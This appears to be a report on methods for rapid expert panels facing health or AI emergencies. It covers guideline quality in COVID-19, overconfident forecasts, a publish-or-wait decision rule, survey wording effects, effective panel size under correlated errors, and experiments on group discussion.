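Across both fields, the odds that a panel would give unjustified strong advice were 2.5 times higher with the consensus method than with the evidence-based method. Consensus panels also leaned towards intervening. In the heart guidelines, 113 of their 115 strong recommendations on weak evidence favoured a treatment or procedure, compared with 95 of 117 for the evidence-based method.

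These panels were not in a hurry, and Yao and colleagues did not test whether the advice later proved right. But the study shows what experts tend to do when they are allowed to rely on their own judgement, as rapid panels are. Nearly a third of the heart recommendations labelled evidence-based were also unjustifiably strong, so that label gave limited protection.

A stricter use of the grading system may matter more than the label. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* found that 91 of 104 strong recommendations on weak evidence were justified where panels used GRADE, compared with 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. The two groups differ in much more than their grading, so the whole gap can't be attributed to GRADE. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* is more encouraging for emergencies.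 It found that most of the strong recommendations on weak evidence in a set of national guidelines did fit one of the five situations, although none of the panels had said so. A rapid panel could easily fix that by naming the situation it relies on next to each strong recommendation.

*Analysis of COVID-19 Guideline Quality and Change of Recommendations* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2021) assessed 92 guidelines from 2020. In 67, the writers reported no system for rating evidence or advice, and in 66 they did not say how they had reached agreement. The writers of only 20 reported managing conflicts of interest. Seven guidelines were based on a systematic review, meaning a search for all the relevant studies by a stated method. The average score on AGREE II, the standard checklist for guideline quality, was 30.4% of the maximum. Dagens and colleagues used the same checklist on 18 of the earliest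 guidelines, and gave the WHO's 44%, Spain's 43% and China's 24%. They found no evidence that outsiders had reviewed any of the 18 before release.

A low AGREE II score shows that a guideline's developers skipped good practice or didn't report it, not that their advice was wrong. The checklist was designed for large teams with plenty of time. Haste doesn't explain all of the low scores. The WHO's first COVID-19 guideline scored 64% for rigour of development, while its MERS guideline, by then in its third version, scored 36%.

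### Ranges that were too narrow

Expert forecasts from the same months show the overconfidence more directly, because they are numerical. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, giving for each a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The table shows how often the ranges contained it.

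| Question | Experts | Public, top quarter on a numeracy test | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

On average, 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the true figure, when three should have. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK, and the official count was 75,346. Still, the experts did much better than the public on every question, so relying on common sense instead would have produced worse forecasts.

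The study has weaknesses. The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, they had little incentive to answer carefully, and the four questions are related, so one misjudgement could make several ranges wrong. People also tend to give narrower ranges if they have to name a single best guess first, as these experts did. But specialists in forecasting epidemics made the same mistake. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of American disease modellers between February and May 2020. Recchia and colleagues looked up the results of the survey of 16 and 17 March, in which the combined forecast of 18 modellers gave an 80% chance that the US would report between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March. The US reported 139,061, more than the highest estimate from 15 of the 18 modellers.

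The same modellers gave a very wide range for American deaths by the end of the year, with an upper end of 1.2 million, and the true figure of 379,705 fell inside it. Their nine-month forecast did better than their two-week forecast because its range reflected how uncertain they were.

Readers should widen a panel's ranges rather than shift them upwards, because experts' errors in health emergencies do not always run in the same direction. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, experts predicted more deaths than occurred. Forecasts of AI benchmarks, by contrast, have mostly been too low.

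Asking experts is still worthwhile when data are scarce. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies that compared people with mathematical models during COVID-19, one in Germany and Poland and the other in the UK. People forecast cases better than the models, but the models' combined forecast was better on deaths. In the first weeks of the pandemic, there were few public models to compare people's forecasts with.

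### Procedures built for speed

Zhao and colleagues' review also contains evidence that emergency guidance can be done properly. A WHO rapid advice guideline scored highest of the 92 guidelines, at 72.8%. For this type of guideline, a panel answers a few urgent questions in weeks or a few months, while an ordinary guideline often takes years. Of the seven guidelines based on a systematic review, three were rapid guidelines and three were living guidelines, whose recommendations a standing panel revises whenever important new evidence arrives.

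Rapid panels save most of their time by considering fewer questions. The heart guidelines that Yao and colleagues studied contained a median of 109 recommendations each. A panel that only has to decide whether hospital patients should receive steroids has far less to read and argue about.

They can also shorten the search for evidence. Dagens and colleagues did this in their own rapid review, where one person screened all the titles and a second checked a tenth of those the first had rejected. Zhao and colleagues, who were less rushed, had two people screen every record. Relying on one main screener can save a lot of labour but risks missing studies, and the spot check gives some idea of how many the first person missed.

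A third way to save time is to adapt an existing guideline, as the WHO did in January 2020 when it based its COVID-19 guidance on its guidance for MERS. This is a good way to get basic advice on oxygen and fluids to hospitals quickly. But a panel may also copy the older document's mistakes, so it should label anything carried over from another disease.

Panels can keep the other steps even in an emergency. Zhao and colleagues compared the seven guidelines with eight standards set by the US Institute of Medicine, which cover openness about method and funding, conflicts of interest, a balanced panel, a systematic review, graded evidence, clear wording, outside review and a plan for updating. Six of the seven, including the WHO's rapid advice guideline, met all eight. Dagens and colleagues point out that declaring interests takes little time, and giving the date of the next revision takes even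 less.

Living guidelines address a different problem, that wrong advice tends to stay in circulation. RECOVERY's result was public in June 2020, yet Zhao and colleagues found guidelines from September and October that still did not recommend steroids. A panel that has disbanded can't correct its text, and other people keep copying it. A living guideline requires someone to read the new research every week and call the panel together, possibly for years.

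Nobody has yet shown that rapid or living procedures lead to more accurate advice. Zhao and colleagues found higher AGREE II scores where panels graded their evidence and managed conflicts of interest, but AGREE II gives points for much the same things, which partly explains the link. The argument for these procedures is that they make mistakes easier to see and quicker to correct.

### A rule for choosing the pace

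A panel that could publish now or wait for better evidence is choosing between two possible losses. If the advice is right, every week of waiting loses a week of its benefit. If it is wrong, publishing now means that people follow bad advice. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *t* the number of weeks until evidence settles the matter, *B* the net benefit lost in each week of waiting if the advice is right, and *L* the loss from following it if it is wrong. The panel should publish now if

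(1 − *p*) × *B* × *t* is greater than *p* × *L*.

*L* depends on whether people can undo what they did on the advice. If they can, *L* is only the loss from following the advice for *t* weeks and then changing back. If they can't, *L* is all of the lasting damage, because the evidence arrives too late to prevent it.

Suppose a panel is advising companies about a newly released AI agent that may let outsiders steal customer data. Testers need three weeks to find out whether it does. If it does, each week without protection costs the average company a net $50,000. These figures are invented.

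The panel first considers telling companies to cut the agent off from customer data. This costs a company $10,000 a week in lost work and $5,000 to reverse, so *L* is $35,000 if the danger is not real. The panel thinks there is a 60% chance that it is not. On average, waiting would lose 0.4 × $50,000 × 3 = $60,000, and publishing now would lose 0.6 × $35,000 = $21,000. The panel should publish immediately, even though it thinks the measure is probably unnecessary. It should wait only if it is more than 81% sure that there is no danger.

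The panel also considers telling companies to replace the agent and everything they have built on it, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 million. Suppose the panel is now much more worried and is 80% sure that the danger is real. Waiting loses 0.8 × $50,000 × 3 = $120,000 on average, but publishing now loses 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000. The panel should wait for the tests. It would need to be 93% sure that the danger is real to justify publishing now.

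The two recommendations also work together, because once companies have cut the agent off, waiting to replace it costs them only the $10,000 a week in lost work. An organiser under pressure to recommend something drastic can therefore look for a cheap, reversible measure that makes it safe to wait.

This rough calculation shows that a panel's overconfidence does the most damage when its advice is irreversible. For the reversible advice, the answer would be the same if the panel were 80% sure instead of 60%. The irreversible advice requires a panel to be 93% sure, and the British experts who said they were 75% sure were right less than half the time. A stated 93% is not enough to justify publishing irreversible advice without checking the basis for that figure.

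The rule also fits the situations in which GRADE accepts strong advice based on weak evidence. In a life-threatening illness, *B* is large because a patient left untreated this week may die the next. When a treatment could cause a catastrophe, *L* is large, and the panel should advise against the treatment until it knows more.

Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong. The first is the harm done by advice that sounds cautious. A panel could reverse its guideline against steroids, but not the deaths of patients on ventilators who would have lived with dexamethasone. The second is how long people go on following bad advice. The panel may withdraw it in a day, but *t* should run until people stop following it, which for steroids was months later in some places. A reversal can also damage trust. Ruggeri and colleagues warn panels not to "overcommit too early", and give the example of official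 advice in some countries that masks would do little against COVID-19, which later evidence contradicted.

An organiser can sometimes do better than publishing or waiting by advising a measure for some users first and saying in advance which result would change the advice. Similarly, the RECOVERY trial gave some patients the drug and compared them with others who did not get it, so some patients benefited while the evidence came in.

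### Where the comparison with AI weakens

RECOVERY produced an answer within three months because it could recruit patients through 176 organisations in Britain's National Health Service, test several drugs at once and measure results by counting deaths, as *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes. AI has few trials of any kind, and one of them, the 2025 trial of novices doing laboratory work with language models, was designed to answer one question about one danger. For most AI risks, nobody knows how long the evidence will take to arrive. Before a panel decides to wait for evidence, it should find out who is collecting it and when they will finish, because if nobody is, waiting only allows more time for discussion.

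AI risks also change faster than diseases. Three years after RECOVERY, American treatment guidelines still recommended steroids as the main therapy for hospital patients who needed oxygen, according to *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*. By contrast, a careful test of an AI model may be of little use in judging the model that replaces it a few months later. Criminals, unlike viruses, can also read a panel's advice and work around it. Advice on AI therefore needs an earlier expiry date than most medical advice, and a regularly updated document suits it better than a single statement.

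The largest difference between health emergencies and AI is access to evidence. Any hospital with COVID-19 patients could study the disease, and the articles that Ruggeri and colleagues reviewed covered 142 countries. Outside cryptographers did not have that kind of access to the encryption weaknesses, though secrecy may well have been right in that case. A living guideline depends on a steady supply of evidence that its authors can read, and in AI the companies under discussion often control that evidence.

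AI panels have one advantage over doctors. Much of their advice concerns software, and a company can often switch a feature off and turn it back on a week later. When advice is this easy to reverse, a panel can reasonably publish quickly and be wrong fairly often, provided it keeps meeting and tells people when to switch back.

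## Writing questions a panel can answer

The morning after a new model is announced, a minister might ask, "Will this model make cyberattacks much worse?" Ten experts on a panel could all say yes and mean different things, and no later event could show that any of them was wrong.

Expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements where data are missing, suits only some questions. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations on climate science and energy technology, points out in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. He also writes in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to research. If testers can find out within days whether a new AI model can break into a copy of a hospital's network,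 they should run the test. The panel can then work on questions that tests won't settle, such as how criminals will use the model.

### Turning a worry into a question

Suppose the minister is responsible for a country's 400 public hospitals and has to decide whether to pay for extra security staff. (The country and all its figures are invented.)

The organiser first has to choose a quantity. "Worse" could mean more attacks, costlier attacks or attacks by less skilled people, and one can rise without the others. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters of AI often confuse: a capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and society feels the effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Similarly, one panel member may be thinking of a model that finds flaws during a test, while another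 is thinking of hospitals that turn patients away. The minister's decision depends on what happens to hospitals, so the quantity to forecast is the number of hospitals that have to cancel appointments because of ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money.

The population is the 400 public hospitals and excludes private clinics and dentists. The period runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027 because the staff budget covers those six months.

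The comparison case is harder. The health ministry counted 6, 9, 8, 11 and 10 affected hospitals in the last five half-years, so the number was already rising before the model existed. A fair comparison is with the same six months without the model, which nobody will observe. The organiser can instead ask the panel for two estimates, one if the company puts the model on sale in January and one if it holds the model back until July. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions like these because they show what a decision would change. Only one of the two conditions will come true, so only one estimate can be scored.

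The condition can also mislead. A member may reason that the company would hold the model back only if its testers had found something alarming, and that rival models must then be nearly as dangerous. The member would then raise their estimate for the world without the model. Adding "for commercial reasons" to the condition removes most of the problem.

Finally, the question needs a resolution criterion that states the source, the date someone will check it, and what happens if the source disappears. The finished question might read: "If the company puts the model on sale in January, how many of the 400 public hospitals will cancel at least 20 appointments in one day because of ransomware between 1 January and 30 June 2027, according to the health ministry's incident list on 30 September 2027?"

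A test this precise may miss what people care about. Sarma and colleagues argue that public forecasting sites have to choose narrow, checkable definitions of AGI, which are easier to meet, so their forecast dates are probably too early for broader definitions. The two-year wait in the Millennium Prize question had the opposite effect. Other organisers use less mechanical tests. The Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its own panel agree that it has, which keeps the broad meaning but depends on the opinions of future members. In the forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed, some questions about risk depended on OpenAI's published ratings of its own models. Those ratings are easy to look up, but they leave the judgement to the company. A rapid panel can ask both a narrow question and a broad one, and say which it expects to be able to score.

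Panel members also need to make the same assumptions. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. They gave everyone the same definition and told them to ignore systems whose capacity for welfare was much lower than a human's. For many of the later questions, the experts also had to assume that the first such system would be built with machine learning by 2040. The median expert put the chance of one existing by 2040 at only 40%, so those later answers describe a future the panel thought would probably not happen, and quoting them without the assumption would misreport them.

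### Facts and values in separate questions

In an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern each of 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In their report on the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents thought a development especially likely, especially disastrous or both.

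The organiser should ask separately how likely the event is and how much damage it would do, because a minister would respond very differently to a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster. The 272-expert study by Saeri and colleagues has a severity scale for the damage question. How much the country should pay to avoid the damage is a question of values. Cybersecurity specialists have no special authority on that, though they can say what a measure costs and whether it works.

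The word "much" in the minister's original question also calls for a value judgement. The ministry might decide that its existing staff could cope with anything short of a doubling. The panel can then estimate the probability that ransomware will disrupt at least 20 hospitals, twice the latest count, without having to agree on what "much worse" means.

Questions that ask for advice also need defined terms. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, on two flame retardants, the experts said they had defined "policy action" in different ways and that misread questions may have influenced the results. They also wanted an option to answer "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", which they considered very different from low confidence. A panel of hospital managers and malware specialists needs that option even more, and the organiser only has to add one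 box.

### Two wordings, decades apart

AI Impacts' surveys also contain the best-known example of how much wording can matter. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were to judge feasibility, regardless of adoption.

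A job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. The date given for every job should therefore be no later than the date given for every task, but in all three surveys it was more than sixty years later.

| Survey | Every task: year with a 50% chance | Every occupation: year with a 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
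| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 dates combine 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. The two versions of the question differed in more than that wording. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the occupation version first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could naturally lead people to give later dates, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

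The form of the answer also mattered. A random half of respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave its chance of happening by certain years. For the task question, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the raw answers behind this gap. The median respondent asked for a year said there would be a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%.

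Adamczewski combines all the versions into one estimate, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This avoids choosing one wording, but averaging two answers can't show which question people understood properly. Adamczewski also finds that other writers have reported the task date (2047) far more widely than the occupation date (2116), so most of the public heard only the earlier one. Reports can also get the definitions wrong. Sarma and colleagues report both dates, but at one point describe the task date as when machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person, a much lower standard that comes from an older survey.

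These dates are now mainly of historical interest. The latest survey, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, is from 2024. The wording effect is still useful to panel organisers.

Some changes of wording matter much less. In 2023 AI Impacts also tried three versions of a question about whether AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. It is hard to predict which questions are sensitive to wording, but an organiser can test the most important one by writing two versions and giving each to a random half of the panel. With 30 members the test will detect only a big difference, but a big difference means that the panel's figure depends on the wording. When a decision has a deadline, organisers should ask for the probability that the event will happen by that date. Whatever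 form of answer they ask for, they should specify it in the published statement.

### How good questions still get bad answers

Members should answer in numbers, because words such as "likely" hide disagreement. Morgan's review describes an exercise with science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among advisers by a factor of about 10,000. A panel could unanimously agree that an attack is "likely" even if its members' probability estimates differed widely.

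The best-documented problem with numerical estimates is overconfidence, as with the British experts' ranges for COVID-19. In 2004 the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. The width depended a lot on how the researchers asked. Ranges were wider when people gave the low and high ends as separate answers, perhaps because each end made them think of different reasons. Organisers can also test members on questions whose answers are already known. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman argue in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that policymakers should check experts' estimates as critically as they check data, since highly regarded experts often judge no better than novices.

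Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If the briefing pack mentions a vendor's estimate that attacks will rise by 40%, members' answers will tend to move towards 40%, even among members who don't trust the vendor. A sample answer in the questionnaire can have the same effect. The obvious remedy is to keep other people's estimates out of the pack and collect each member's own figure before circulating any.

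A rapid panel is especially prone to availability bias, the tendency to think an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. Its members meet while everyone is talking about one dramatic demonstration. Putting past figures at the top of the question helps. Someone who has just read that ransomware disrupted 10 hospitals in the last six months will need a reason to predict 100 in the next six. Past figures are a much better anchor than a headline, but they can keep forecasts too close to the past when something has changed, and experts' forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. So members should be free to depart from the figures, as long as they write down why.

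Scenarios cause problems because they combine several events into one story. Morgan raises concerns about them in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group for the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average was about three times as high, although two events together can't be more probable than either one alone.

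FRI's LEAP survey had a different bundling problem. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. FRI then reported that experts gave this a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to this reading. Panel members had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like that scenario. The institute has since corrected its wording. The world could look most like the rapid scenario without any new cure for cancer, so readers can infer little from the figure about the probability of all four feats.

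An organiser can ask about each event separately, but the chance of all of them happening depends on how they are related. If four feats each have a 70% chance and are independent, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. If the same advance would produce all of them at once, the chance of all four is 70%. The panel therefore also has to say how likely each event is if those before it on the list have happened.

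Very small probabilities are the least trustworthy answers a panel can give. In a 2023 FRI survey, respondents who estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with some rare events listed for comparison, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The listed events may themselves have acted as anchors, so neither figure is clearly better. If a panel's estimate of the risk of a $10 billion loss depended as much on the answer format, the expected loss would be $500 million in one format and about $670 in the other, and a cost-benefit calculation could justify almost anything. It is safer to ask about the steps that would have to come first, especially any that have happened before, and to report only a rough order of magnitude for the catastrophe itself.

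### A template for one probability

The minister wants the probability that ransomware will disrupt a given hospital. If members estimate that directly, it is hard to say what a range means, because a hospital is either disrupted or not and nobody observes the "true" probability. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities that experts might observe themselves. So members estimate how many of the 400 hospitals ransomware will disrupt, and the organiser divides by 400.

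The table shows one member's answers, assuming that the model goes on sale in January. The member first reads the definitions and the five past counts.

| Question, in this order | Answer | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible number? | 8 | Good: separate questions for the two ends give wider ranges |
| What is the highest plausible number? | 40 | Good, for the same reason |
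| What is your best estimate? | 15 | Some: ranges tend to be narrower when the best estimate comes first |
| How confident are you, from 50 to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? | 70% | Good: less overconfidence than with a range at a fixed level |
| What would most likely prove you wrong? | Criminals move on to private clinics | Little direct evidence, but it records the reasoning |

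The best estimate of 15 disrupted hospitals out of 400 puts a given hospital's chance of disruption at 3.75%, with a range of 2 to 10%. If the company holds the model back, the same member's best estimate is 11, so by this estimate releasing the model adds about four disrupted hospitals. This member also puts the chance of 20 or more at 25%, which answers the minister's question about a doubling.

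The template's confidence question is unusual because most questionnaires fix the confidence level and ask for, say, an 80% range. A team led by Andrew Speirs-Bridge found in 2010 that experts were less overconfident when they set the range first and then said how sure they were. People seem to be better at judging a range they have already written down than at producing one to match a given confidence level.

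Members will choose different confidence levels, so the organiser has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. A simple way is to stretch each side of the range in proportion. Going from 70% to 90% multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/70, which turns this member's range of 8 to 40 into roughly 6 to 47. This straight-line rule is only a convention, and the stretched range may still be too narrow.

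None of these experiments involved a panel reacting to AI news under time pressure. The developers of the health-care reference methods drew on reviews and controlled experiments, but found a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice an organiser has to make. An organiser can still test the template in use. If members give ranges they are 70% sure of for ten unrelated questions that resolve within a few months, and only four ranges contain the right answer, the organiser should widen the panel's next set of ranges before anyone acts on them.

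## Choosing the panel, and how many independent opinions it holds

Even a well-written question gets a poor answer if everyone on the panel makes the same mistake. Suppose ten specialists estimate how many of the 400 hospitals ransomware will disrupt, and all of them learned about the new model from the company's announcement. If the announcement exaggerates what the model can do, all ten will probably guess too high. Adding another 240 specialists who have read the same announcement would hardly improve the estimate.

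### Effective panel size

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so part of their error cancels. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. The effective panel size is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the actual panel.

Let *n* be the number of experts and σ² the variance of each expert's error, which measures how far off a typical expert is. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the average correlation between two experts' errors. It is 0 if knowing one expert's error doesn't help to predict another's, and 1 if their errors always move together. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of size ρσ², divided by *n*²:

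(*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²) / *n*² = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. The two variances are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

and this *m* is the effective panel size. With ρ = 0.3, ten experts count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, and 250 experts count as 250/75.7, or about 3.3. However many people join, the panel can't exceed 1/ρ.

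| Panel members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 250 | 250 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

In the hospital example, suppose a typical expert's estimate is off by ten hospitals. The average of ten independent experts would be off by about three. With ρ = 0.3, the average of ten would be off by about six, and the average of 250 by about five and a half. An organiser would do better to look for less similar members than to add more. Ten experts with ρ = 0.2 count as 3.6 independent ones, more than a panel of any size can reach with ρ = 0.3.

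*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) attributes the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the same idea to sources of advice and found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) found a similar pattern in forecasting data, where the common averaging methods stopped improving after about 30 forecasters.

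The formula assumes that the experts are about equally accurate and that the organiser takes a simple average. It also leaves out any bias the whole panel shares on every question. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have mostly guessed too low, but ρ measures only how errors vary together around each person's usual error, so a panel with a low ρ could still guess too low every time. The effective panel size measures how much separate information the panel has, so ten independent amateurs may score higher than three excellent but similar specialists and still give a worse answer.

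### Estimating ρ

An organiser can estimate ρ from questions whose outcomes are already known. An expert's error on a question is their forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The organiser calculates the correlation between each pair of experts' errors across all the questions, then averages these correlations.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did this for three 2024 AI models from different companies, on 568 Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation for people at 0.1 to 0.3. This method makes forecasters look more dependent than they are, because they all face the same outcome. If everyone rightly gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, they all have the same error of −0.8.

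A panel assembled in two days usually has no track record from which to estimate how correlated its experts are, and a short record doesn't help much. With 20 settled questions, a measured correlation of 0.3 between two experts is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Cooke and Kallen tested real expert panels and could rule out independence in about half of them. These tended to be the panels that had answered the most test questions, so some of the others may have answered too few for dependence to show.

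The organiser can instead calculate the effective size for a low and a high value of ρ and publish both. A panel of 30 counts as nearly eight people if ρ is 0.1 and as about two if ρ is 0.5. This would be more honest than treating the 30 as independent. Most mathematical methods for combining judgements assume independence, as Wilson (2017) notes in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*.

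### Why experts on AI are wrong together

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a simple model of this for AI agents, in which each document has its own error and each reader's error is the average of the errors in the documents they read. If everyone reads ten documents and the whole panel shares three of them, the correlation between two readers' errors is 0.3. If they share eight, it is 0.8.

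The day after an AI company's announcement, most news articles and blog posts about it will repeat what the company wrote, so a panel member who has read ten of them may in effect have read one document. The organiser can ask some members to start from other evidence, such as hospital incident records or tests of earlier models, and to give an estimate before reading the announcement. These members will know less at first, so the organiser should share all the evidence once the first estimates are in.

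Members from the same professional circle may have had the same teachers and employers, and may be in the same group chats. Increasingly, they may also have asked the same AI models. Spiro looked for signs of this in Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People's forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but only because both were moving towards the truth. However, the test would have missed an influence of the size Spiro estimated about three times out of four. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models Spiro tested, so they had less reason to copy them than a tired hospital manager who has to comment on an unfamiliar model by Sunday night.

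Editing a shared document adds to the problem. Whoever writes the first draft chooses which risks to list and perhaps suggests a number, and later contributors react to that draft. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt find that social influence makes group judgment worse when people decide one after another, which is roughly how people comment on a live draft. As with anchoring, the remedy is to collect everyone's figures before sharing a draft.

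Self-selection can do even more damage, because it shifts the average. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 specialists are very worried and put the chance of serious harm at 60%, while the other 900 put it at 10%. The average for the field is 15%. The organiser invites everyone, and half of the worried specialists accept but only a tenth of the others. The panel then has 50 worried members and 90 others, and its average is 28%. With the same mix of opinions and the same acceptance rates, inviting 100,000 specialists would produce a panel of 14,000 and the same 28%. People who have built a career or a product around the risk are also more likely to volunteer.

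### Does talking to each other help?

Experiments on crowds seem to conflict on whether members should see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds they saw the group's average, every member's answer or nothing, depending on the question.

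When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. A minister who saw only the final answers could mistake the students' agreement and confidence for accuracy.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that seeing other people's estimates can make a group's average more accurate. In 13 online groups of 40, each member saw the average answer of four others. After two revisions, the error of the group's average had fallen from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. It hardly changed in groups whose members revised their answers alone. People whose first estimates were more accurate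 tended to revise them less, so the average moved toward their estimates.

In another 13 groups, everyone saw only the answer of one central person. The error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that person's estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. The researchers had chosen the central person at random, and people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another. A real panel's chair should know more than a randomly chosen member, but the members may follow a confident chair on subjects the chair knows little about.

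The results of these two studies are more alike than their conclusions suggest, because in both experiments the members' agreement grew much faster than their accuracy. In the 13 groups that improved on average, the error fell by about 11%, while the spread of the answers fell by about 43%.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, got a much better result from discussion. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members answered eight general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. At the end, everyone could revise their answers alone. On the questions they had not discussed, this improved the average by less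 than 3%, so the gain did not come from a second try.

The groups' advantage came from combining separate discussions, and it appeared only with three or more groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors were more likely to cancel. Averaging the revised answers of five people from five different groups was more accurate than averaging all 5,180 first answers.

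Discussion within one large group is less reliable. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), 4,000 people in groups of 20 answered a question, then either chatted online for three minutes or exchanged only their numbers. Accuracy improved in 54% of the groups that chatted and 45% of those that exchanged numbers, and neither rate was statistically distinguishable from 50%. Chatting improved 69% of groups when more than half of the first estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the true answer, but only 40% when fewer than half were. The outcome also depended on whether the person who wrote the most messages was on that side, and talkative people were no more accurate than anyone else.

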